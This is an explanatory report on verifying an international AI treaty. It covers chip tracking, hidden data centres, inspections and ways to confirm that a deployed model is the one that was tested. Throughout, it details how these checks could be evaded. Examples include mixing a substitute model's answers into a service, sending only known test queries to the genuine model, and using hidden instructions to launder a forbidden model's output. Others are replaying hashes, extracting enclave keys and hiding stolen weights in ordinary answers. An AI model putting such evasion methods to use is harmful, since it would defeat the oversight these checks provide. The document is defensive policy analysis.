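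Inspectors could also restrict how fast data moves. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only very slowly with other groups. A limit of one megabyte a second would be enough to send users about 250,000 tokens of plain text every second, at four bytes each. But groups jointly training the 400-billion-weight model would need more than nine days for each 800-gigabyte exchange of updates, and training needs many exchanges. A single group working alone at 40 per cent of full speed would take about six years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Researchers keep finding ways to train with smaller and less frequent exchanges, which weakens this restriction.

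One advantage of power meters is that their readings don't pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. But measurements by Kimpson and colleagues showed that a meter can rule out little by itself, partly because a chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia A100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers. A chip that spends half the day on declared 16-bit work could therefore use the other half to perform as many hidden 8-bit operations as it could 16-bit operations in a full day.

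Rerunning the declared work requires a computer cluster that both sides can trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspectors supply and operate the machines. The inspected party controls the room around them and can block radio signals, search people as they leave and limit the inspectors to a short answer, such as "compliant". The rerun could still give a false result if the inspectors have to use chips designed by the inspected party and those designs contain a backdoor.

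### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could also keep a record of the programs it runs and sign that record with a secret key. The same key could help prove where the chip is. An inspector's server would send the chip a question and time the signed reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away, because no signal can travel faster than light. But someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device near the server and move the chip anywhere.

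This makes the key a valuable target, and the record of hardware security is discouraging. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers on small budgets broke the security features of leading companies' chips. Engineers often can't fix such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, put the monitoring in a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it and can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure holds both the processor and the chip. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its keys, and its designers could also make it destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.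 According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the enclosure could hold one chip or a whole rack, but it must let out a great deal of heat.

A party that wanted to cheat might find it easier to compromise devices at the factory than to break the enclosure. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose placing cameras and foreign staff in the factories and intensively testing about one device in 1,000. If a party added 1,000 compromised devices, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With 10,000 compromised devices, enough for a large training run, it would almost certainly pick at least one. But Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which would have a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the sample.

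### Tracing chips through their suppliers

Monitoring declared chips can't reveal a site that a party never declared. Scher and Thiergart would look for chips instead of buildings, because a party can split a large run among many small data centres, while nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and track it through every sale and delivery until it was destroyed.

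Nuclear inspection is a good precedent for tracking chips, since it also involves following a scarce material from a small number of suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear item under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The comparison is weaker when inspectors need to establish what the material is for. Weapons-grade uranium is some evidence of its owner's plans, but a chip looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model.

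Supplier records are already fairly good for new chips, but chips sold before anybody was keeping track are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. More work could probably identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

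Knowing who owns the chips also does not establish where they are. Epoch AI had located data centres housing only about 15 per cent of those chips, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources.

### Looking for hidden sites from outside

Satellite images are useful because no government has to give permission for them. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that analysts already use them to follow construction and estimate energy use, partly for commercial customers. A data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment, and infrared images can show where heat is leaving.

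The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes and the time each would need to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. The times are based on an assumed speed of 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | What a satellite might see | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a surprisingly small building | 29 days |
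| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can still detect most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was small and came from a single project, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site too small to detect reliably could complete a forbidden run in less than a year, so a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ couldn't depend on satellites.

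Electricity records have the same problem, because cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses, like data centres, use a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the smaller sizes, inspectors would have too many ordinary sites to rule out.

Verification is harder when a party deliberately hides a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a party could, in principle, run 100,000 H100 chips under the sea. Satellites would probably detect the construction. The finished site would be much harder to find, although maintenance might reveal it. A party could also build in a mine and disguise the work as ordinary digging. A data centre in a mine would be easier to repair than one underwater, and its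 construction would be easier to hide. The paper describes building underwater as much harder than the alternatives, so inspectors should probably worry more about mines.

### Asking people

A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues, and that probably leaves out the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would is 94 per cent. With only 20 people, it would fall to 18 per cent.

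A real state would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so 1 per cent each may be too optimistic. To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person and offer financial rewards. Employees could also see some of what their employer had declared, so that they would know if it was false. In formal interviews, inspectors would look for contradictions between several people's accounts of the same work. Coaching might defeat this, but it also means that more people know about the deception. AI may weaken both methods, because a project that automates most of its engineering needs fewer people who could reveal it.

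A tip or a suspicious satellite image is rarely proof, but inspectors could follow it up with a challenge inspection, in which they demand entry to a particular site at short notice. Finding thousands of undeclared chips would be fairly clear evidence of a violation. Empty racks would be ambiguous, because the party may have moved the chips the night before or the tip may have been wrong.

States also have to agree on how many such visits they will accept. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year during talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. At seven visits a year, inspectors would need almost 50 years to see each of 335 large data centres once, so they would have to choose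 the sites carefully.

### Three plans for a full system

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers: security features built into chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to work alone, so a state that cheats has to defeat all six. If each layer had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 98 per cent. They are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a state that can keep its engineers quiet about one trick can probably keep them quiet about several. The plan uses satellite images, cameras and design checks only as supplements, because a determined state could get round them.

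Scher and Thiergart start from what governments might want to check, then list ways to check it. They often propose physical access as a substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The FlexHEG reports propose doing most of the checking inside the chip's enclosure, with a device that could also enforce the rules by blocking forbidden work.

| Plan | What is ready now | What needs development | How long it would take |
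|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, with some preparation | Secure chip features, network taps, sensors and trusted clusters | Chip features would take longest, since states may have to replace existing chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Most of the other methods | Under two years to design and test one kind of FlexHEG; years for most methods |
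| FlexHEG reports | Existing security chips and tamper-resistant cases, as a stopgap | A design that rival states trust, and supervised factories | A basic version "relatively quickly"; high assurance only "given sufficient time" |

Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate covers design and testing. Installing the devices on millions of chips would come afterwards.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these, and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring known chips. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but only three include inspections of chip factories. They see hidden sites as the most likely point of failure, and smaller sites will begin to matter as better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips. They also caution that research on detecting hidden sites may be less productive than research on the other problems, so detection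 shouldn't necessarily get all the money.

#### Prototypes and doubts in 2026

Some parts of these systems existed before 2026. Baker and colleagues mention a limited, open-source version of the signed records that chips could keep of their work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026 from the developers' own point of view. Amodo is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting H100 servers with monitoring equipment that a government-funded red team will try to defeat. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make the results more useful than a company demonstration. But a rack holds only a few dozen chips, while a frontier data centre can have hundreds of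 thousands.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which would be cheap by the industry's standards. Cankaya's working paper sets a target of installing a complete system within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet met these design goals at a large site.

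*If you can't trust then verify* argues that rivals can agree to physical inspection but probably never to shared chips, because each would suspect the other's spies of tampering with the design. This criticism applies to any plan that needs a chip both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use a passive splitter, which each side can examine. Aarne and Petrie would put two security processors in series, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc would then need to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

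People may be in shorter supply than equipment. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes AI verification for treaties as a tiny field, with almost nobody working on it in mainland China. That may be starting to change. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses what the two countries could check together, has both American and Chinese co-authors. A future inspectorate would also have to compete for staff. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

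### Objections to letting inspectors in

Few states would let a rival's inspectors enter a military base to look at computers. States could instead move large collections of AI chips into buildings that contain nothing else worth spying on. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only one explicitly includes gathering chips into monitored facilities. Moving the chips would be expensive, but inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

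Separation leaves open how a treaty should treat AI that the armed forces run for themselves. If the treaty exempted military sites, a party could carry out a forbidden training run on a base. The treaty might instead allow each base a small number of chips, but 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten months, so the limit would have to be well below 1,000, and somebody would still have to check that bases kept to it.

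Companies will object that inspectors could steal their models or methods, though counting chips reveals little about either. Under most of the proposals for checking what the chips are doing, the sensitive data stays with the owner and inspectors receive only hashes or a short verdict. The owner still has to trust that the checking equipment does nothing else, so Baker and colleagues want simple, open designs that both sides can take apart.

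Inspectors might be spies. States faced this problem in nuclear arms control and had their own officials accompany inspectors throughout each visit. Cankaya also proposes mixing people of different backgrounds in each team so that they watch one another. Sensors that scan for hidden transmitters would send the inspectors only an alarm. An escort can't stop inspectors from remembering the layout of a building, and a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear bases were.

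A rival could also use monitoring equipment as a weapon. If it could trigger the fuses in a FlexHEG remotely, it could destroy a country's AI chips in a crisis. The designers therefore propose keeping the self-destruct system separate from the processor that communicates with the outside world, so that only physical tampering can set it off. Baker and colleagues suggest that any system that blocks forbidden work should require several parties to approve an enforcement action.

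A hash mismatch could result from cheating, but also from a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. Unless the cause can be established, a cheat could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment, or a suspicious rival could treat every fault as cheating. Cankaya recommends thorough testing beforehand, to learn what ordinary errors look like, and an agreed procedure in which the owner discloses more until both sides know the cause. These measures seem essential, because a system that screens millions of jobs a day will produce some errors even if everybody is honest.

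All of this costs money and reduces privacy to some extent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judged that states would probably accept less expense and intrusion for checks on AI than for checks on nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

### Visiting an office and inspecting a data centre

Testing agreements were not designed for this kind of inspection. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI said that some of the experiments he wanted could be done only inside the companies. A visit to a developer's office might make them possible. A tester there could work with a model's weights without taking a copy, using a computer connected to a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. That would greatly improve model access, but the tester would still see only what was available through the connection. An inspector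 at the data centre could count the machines, trace the cables and ask what is in the other rooms, perhaps without ever querying the model.

Published terms don't show whether any testing agreement allows the second kind of visit. The American agreements are unpublished, and the "priority technical access" that Google DeepMind promised UK AISI could cover many kinds of access.

Belfield proposed in 2024 that trial audits and inspections of data centres should be the fifth phase, after governments had tested frontier models, built up a network of institutes, agreed on safeguards and begun monitoring them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects with the AI security institutes, and a chip count at one willing company's data centre would be an inexpensive first pilot. Inspectors would learn how long a count takes and how often an honest company's list of chips is wrong, though not how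 a hostile state behaves.

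## Identifying the model in use while protecting its secrets

The illustrative treaty also requires that the deployed model be the one inspectors tested. Counting chips would not reveal a swap, because a party could switch models on declared chips in a declared building.

### How a tested model and a public model drift apart

An institute tests a snapshot of the model through an interface, as happened with the early version of o1, while the developer keeps working on the model. The developer may train it further, add refusals, or quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run. On release day, the company connects its public interface to the finished weights. Software on its servers then decides which copy of which model answers each query, and may send some queries to a smaller model when the service is busy. The user sees an answer and a model name,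 but the name is only a label the operator attaches.

Most of these changes are innocent. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer also has a commercial reason to swap versions, since the version that does best in an outside test may not be the most useful one to sell. The paper compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel and other readings. An AI developer could use a much cruder method, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the machines throughout.

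Most research on detecting model swaps concerns companies that charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. A state cheating on the treaty would want to serve a more capable model than the one it had declared, and would probably pay extra to do so. Methods that work by making fraud unprofitable are therefore much weaker against a state.

### Comparing outputs

The least demanding check uses only queries. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from a reference copy of a model and from a public service, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. They used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer.

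To compare two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Let *a* be the average count for two reference answers, *b* the average for two answers from the service, and *c* the average for one of each. The distance between the two sets is then

*a* + *b* − 2*c*

If all three averages are 12, the distance is 0. If answers from different sets agree in 10 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often chance produces a distance at least that large.

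With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one round on 1,000 examples. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model would. The test can't distinguish changed weights from changed settings.

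A government institute usually has no reference copy of a closed model. It could instead save the model's answers from its pre-release test and compare the public service's answers with them, because the method can also compare a service with its own earlier answers. The operator would have to keep the same settings, and any legitimate update would also trigger the test.

The test is easy to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a quantised model produced 20 per cent of the answers and the genuine model produced the rest, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, no better than chance. An operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned could at best identify their family and maker, and a hidden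 instruction could usually make them give the name of a different model.

Later tests cope better with mixtures if the auditor has the claimed model's weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that compares the service's answers with answers the auditor generates on a reference copy. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the reference copy to calculate how improbable each of the service's answers is. Honest operators' choices of settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words, shift the scores of all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The auditor therefore corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. In one set-up, more than seven in a batch of 200 counted as evidence of a swap.

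Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 ordinary honest services, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of audits of any one service. They also simulated dishonest services in which a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitute at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests, adapted to the same conditions, detected no substitutes in the main short-answer trials. The queries for an audit cost less than 16 cents, and the audit also took a few minutes on one chip.

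In the same experiments, when Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, stood in for its successor Qwen3.8-27B on long answers, the method caught it at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the older model wrote 100 of the 400 answers. This is a problem for a treaty because a forbidden model would probably also be a close relative of the tested one, since the easiest way to make it would be to train the tested model further. False alarms would also matter more under a treaty than in commerce. With monthly audits and a 6.9 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest operator would face a false accusation almost once a year. One service that ran the genuine model but added its own hidden instructions failed between 79 and 99 per cent of audits.

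Log-probabilities would make comparisons more sensitive, since even quantisation changes them noticeably. But operators can withhold them, or supply genuine ones only when they suspect an audit. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI's public interface returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

An inspector also shouldn't treat a passed output test as proof of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that passing such a test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A state could serve the forbidden model only to its army, and an inspector could then send the public service a million queries without reaching the forbidden model.

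### Recomputing sampled answers

Inspectors can learn much more from each answer if they can run the tested weights on a trusted machine. They feed in the question and the operator's answer, then check whether those weights would have produced that answer. This is difficult because models pick their words partly at random and chips round numbers differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and still produced 80 different outputs.

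Token-DiFR handles the randomness in a model's output by having the operator and the inspector use the same seed. In one common method of choosing tokens, the model scores each possible token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose two tokens score 5.0 and 4.6 and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so the software picks the second token. An inspector with the same seed generates the same random numbers. If the inspector's chip calculates 4.59 instead of 4.6, the second token still has the higher total. If the operator reports the first token, the gap of about 0.4 between the totals is too large for rounding to explain.

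In their experiments on models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. About 300 tokens were enough to detect heavy quantisation almost perfectly, while subtler changes took thousands. The test worked less well when the two sides used different chips, and for one model the standard score could no longer detect the smallest changes, such as slightly more random word choice. The operator's costs don't rise, and the inspector can check a finished answer three to five times as fast as the operator generated it, because the chip can process all the answer's tokens at once.

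Companies have their own reasons to want such a check. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use recomputation on a separate, isolated server to catch someone stealing a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers.

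A related method needs only about two tokens to detect heavy quantisation. The operator sends a compressed record of the model's activations along with the answer, and the inspector compares it with a record from the tested weights. A match shows that the tested weights could have processed the text, but not that they wrote it. An operator could write the answer with a forbidden model, then run the text through the tested model and send the resulting record. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would save a dishonest company no money on computation, but a state might be willing to pay to run both models.

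Shared seeds close that loophole but leave others. The operator could hand over only the answers that the tested model wrote. To prevent this, it must first commit to a record of all its traffic, as network taps on the building's outside links would require. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the record, as they would with chips. The operator also should not choose the seeds alone, because it could try many until the tested model produced the words it wanted.

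Even with honest seeds, an operator could use hidden instructions to evade the check. The operator could put a user's question to the forbidden model, paste the answer into an instruction the user never sees, and have the tested model repeat it. Recomputation would confirm that the tested model had written every word. Inspectors would catch this only if they, or a program they trusted, examined the complete input as well as the answer.

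### Fixing the weights with a hash

Comparing hashes would spare inspectors from handling the weights, since even an 800-gigabyte model has a hash that fits on one line. Inspectors would record the hash of the model they test, then later ask for the hash of the model in service and check whether the two match.

A hash of the weights doesn't stop cheating on its own, because the operator has known the right answer since the day of the test and can send it again. If the inspectors ask for a hash of the weights combined with a random number they have just chosen, an old answer no longer works. But a hash only identifies a file and doesn't show which file the chips have loaded, so the operator can keep the tested model on a drive, calculate the hash from that copy and go on serving a different model.

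Someone the inspectors trust therefore has to see the weights as they are hashed and confirm that the same weights answer the queries, including on the day of the test. Otherwise an operator could run the test on a weak model but hand over the hash of a strong one, and the strong model would then pass every later check.

Recomputation is one way to check that the model with a given hash is the one the chips are running. The inspectors load the file with that hash on their trusted machine and check whether it reproduces randomly chosen answers from the service. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a commercial version of this idea. The operator publishes a hash of its model and, with each answer, commits to the scores used to choose every word. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, so the operator can't tell which requests it will have to justify. The operator has to store about a kilobyte per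 token for the largest open models. *IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest operator is trying to save money, which is the wrong assumption for a state.

Even quantising a model or fixing a minor fault also changes its hash, so a treaty would need a list of approved hashes and a quick way to add to it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes such a list for AI systems that help award public grants. The agency signs the list in advance and stores it in a public log, so that nobody can change it later to fit what the system did.

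The list would have to cover more than weights, because an AI agent also depends on its standing instructions, its tools and the documents it can search. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proposes a separate hash for each component and treats checking these hashes as a different test from judging the agent's answers. For a treaty on capability, the tools could matter as much as the weights, since a model that fails a hacking test with a plain command line might pass it with better software.

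### Attestation by the hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. It can act as the trusted witness that a hash needs, by producing an attestation, a signed statement about what it is running. Combining the designs in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives roughly these steps:

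1. When the server starts, the enclave loads the code and the weights and calculates a hash of each.
2. The inspector sends a random number, so that the operator can't replay an old statement.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the test.
5. For each query, the enclave signs the question, any standing instructions, the answer and the hash of the weights together.

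The enclave hashes the weights once, at startup, because rehashing a large model for every answer would be too slow. Each later signature is therefore trustworthy only if the enclave prevents the operator from changing the weights in memory.

The protection slows a model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or just under 3 per cent, and users waited 16 per cent longer for the first token. With a single request, output fell by 15 per cent. A frontier model runs across many chips, which must also protect the data they exchange, so these figures may not apply to one.

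Scher and Thiergart call the full version of this check "proof of same model". An enclave would confirm that the model in service had the same hash as the model that was tested. Inspectors would also rerun parts of the training, as they would to check a training log, to confirm that the declared run produced weights with that hash. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method was one to four years away. They wrote that the principle is well understood, but that it was unclear whether the enclaves in existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

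An operator could still try to cheat by extracting the signing key or tampering with the memory, and unlike an ordinary hacker, it would have unlimited physical access to the machine. It could also run the forbidden model on other servers. An attestation covers only one machine, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips. Ordinary users could protect themselves with software that rejects unsigned answers, but an army using the forbidden model would have no reason to install it.

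Attestation also shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer. An American customer may trust Nvidia's signature, but Chinese inspectors checking an American company would have to accept an American manufacturer's word about an American model.

### Why the inspectors need secrets too

Developers worry about losing their weights, and testers also have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Let *P*ᴅ and *P*ᴛ be what the developer and the tester each want to keep private, and let *R*ᴅ and *R*ᴛ be what each needs to know. A mutual privacy problem exists if *P*ᴅ ∩ *R*ᴛ and *P*ᴛ ∩ *R*ᴅ are both non-empty. For example, the tester might need to know how the developer trained the model, while the developer needs assurance that the tester is staying within the agreed limits, which could require watching the tests.

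Testers have reason to keep their questions out of the developer's training data. They also have reason to hide their methods and scoring, because a developer who knows what they will measure could raise the model's score without otherwise improving the model.

There is a reasonable case for letting the developer watch the testing. After one outside audit of its model, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known how the audit worked. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this can happen, but think deeper access and more information could give testers much of the same benefit while preserving their independence. The case for secrecy is stronger under a treaty, because a seemingly helpful explanation from a rival might be meant to mislead.

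### Giving deeper access without giving away the weights

An interface that runs the tester's analysis on the company's computers lets the weights stay with the company. But in one leading proposal of this kind, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the company must read and approve all the tester's code. This review protects the model but reveals the test to the company, which could still return false results because it owns the computers.

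A secure room has a similar imbalance. Inspectors can work with the weights on a computer with no outside connection, and guards can ensure they leave with only an agreed result. But if the company owns the room, it may have hidden a camera above the keyboard. A neutral intermediary who saw both the model and the tests could solve the problem without new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary. That is already difficult for a company and an institute, and rival states might never agree on one.

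An enclave could act as the intermediary. The developer encrypts its weights and the tester encrypts its questions. Before releasing its key, each side checks the enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running the agreed program. The enclave then runs the test and releases only what both sides have agreed to, such as a score. If it also signs a hash of the weights it tested, inspectors can use that hash to check whether the public service runs the same weights.

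OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, piloted an enclave with UK AISI and Anthropic. The aim was to let a tester run an evaluation without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as an early proof of concept with two important limits. It handled only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and it did not hide the model's architecture from the tester.

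Both limits would matter to an inspector. For agent tasks, an enclave would also have to run tools and a practice network, and show the transcripts only to the inspectors. Many companies regard their models' architecture as a trade secret, and a rival state would be especially interested in it.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator show that the weights behind a published hash produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. The operator's computer generates the proof, a file of numbers that passes a mathematical check if the calculation was right and is practically impossible to forge otherwise. Inspectors can run the check on their own machine, so they don't need to trust the operator's hardware.

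The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Karvonen and colleagues report that one later system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Another took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-weight version. Each new token requires a pass, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take 803 × 2,000 ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or more than 18 days. Preparing the commitments that the proof depends on would add about 23 days.

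Researchers have since greatly reduced the computation needed, mainly by proving less. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a system that adds 98.6 milliseconds, or about 1 per cent, to a ten-second run of the same 13-billion-weight model, but does not prove that the whole calculation was correct. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that works on models with 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of the layers. The method also proves a version of the calculation with simplified rounding, so somebody has to measure separately how closely that version matches the model users get.

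*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) is the paper most directly relevant to closed models. It aims to produce a proof about the calculation that actually ran, including any hidden instructions and reasoning, which anyone could check on an ordinary processor. The proof should not reveal even the model's number of layers. Because real servers are never exact, the method tolerates a small share of irregular calculations and of tokens that break the rules for choosing words. This is harmless in commerce, but a state might use the allowance to let a stronger model choose a few decisive words in a long answer, so a treaty would need to set the limits very low.

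Even a perfect proof covers only the answer it accompanies. It would show a member of the public that the tested model had answered their question, but not that nobody else was using a stronger model.

### Which access creates which risks

Companies' reluctance is easier to judge when the risks are considered separately. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. It calls a risk high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it helps noticeably and low if it helps only a little. The table shows some of the ratings from the report's Access–Risk Matrix. A dash means no rating was given.

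| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals, including weights | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
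| Servers and other computing equipment | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even queries carry some risk, because a thief can train a copy of a model on its answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access overall, but fine-tuning, which changes the model, is one of the best ways for testers to uncover a hidden ability. Fine-tuning a separate copy that the company deletes after the test should remove much of the risk of damaging the public model.

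The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from counts of real incidents, and the report describes them as indicative. Google supported the project. The matrix leaves out government regulators and is mainly about harm to developers, so it barely covers the danger that a host will spy on its inspectors.

Checking a model's identity can require much less access than testing its abilities. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a company could give each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. A hash signed by an enclave serves the same purpose and is better evidence. Recomputation is riskier for the company because the weights have to be on a machine it doesn't fully control. The treaty's parties would have to choose between enclaves, which rely on chips, and recomputation, which relies on guarding a room.

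### Ready for whom?

Charnock and colleagues think companies can already manage the risks of grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that support this view, including passwords that expire automatically, background checks on testers, limits on what each account can do, and contracts with penalties for misuse. None of these requires new technology, and a company that trusts UK AISI enough to give it a helpful-only model could reasonably add fine-tuning access.

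Those controls protect an honest company from a careless or dishonest tester, and they depend partly on courts that both sides accept, which rival states don't have. Treaty inspectors would also have to assume that the host was hostile and that its chips might contain a backdoor, and the host would assume the same about any machine the inspectors brought. Optimism about grey-box access is therefore justified for testing agreements, but it isn't evidence that a treaty could use the same arrangements.

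For a treaty, recomputing randomly chosen answers on a jointly guarded cluster looks more promising than attestation, at least until both sides trust the same chip. Recomputing needs a costly building and machines that each side has examined, but inspectors would not have to trust reports from the operator's own hardware. Attestation could still help as a second, unrelated check that a cheating operator would also have to defeat.

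Testing agreements could start with a much simpler measure, a hash of the tested model, which the published accounts of the institutes' tests don't mention. A company could give UK AISI a hash of each snapshot and another of the version it releases. The company could still lie, but an honest one that had connected the wrong snapshot would find out the same day, and the institute would know which of its results applied to the public model.
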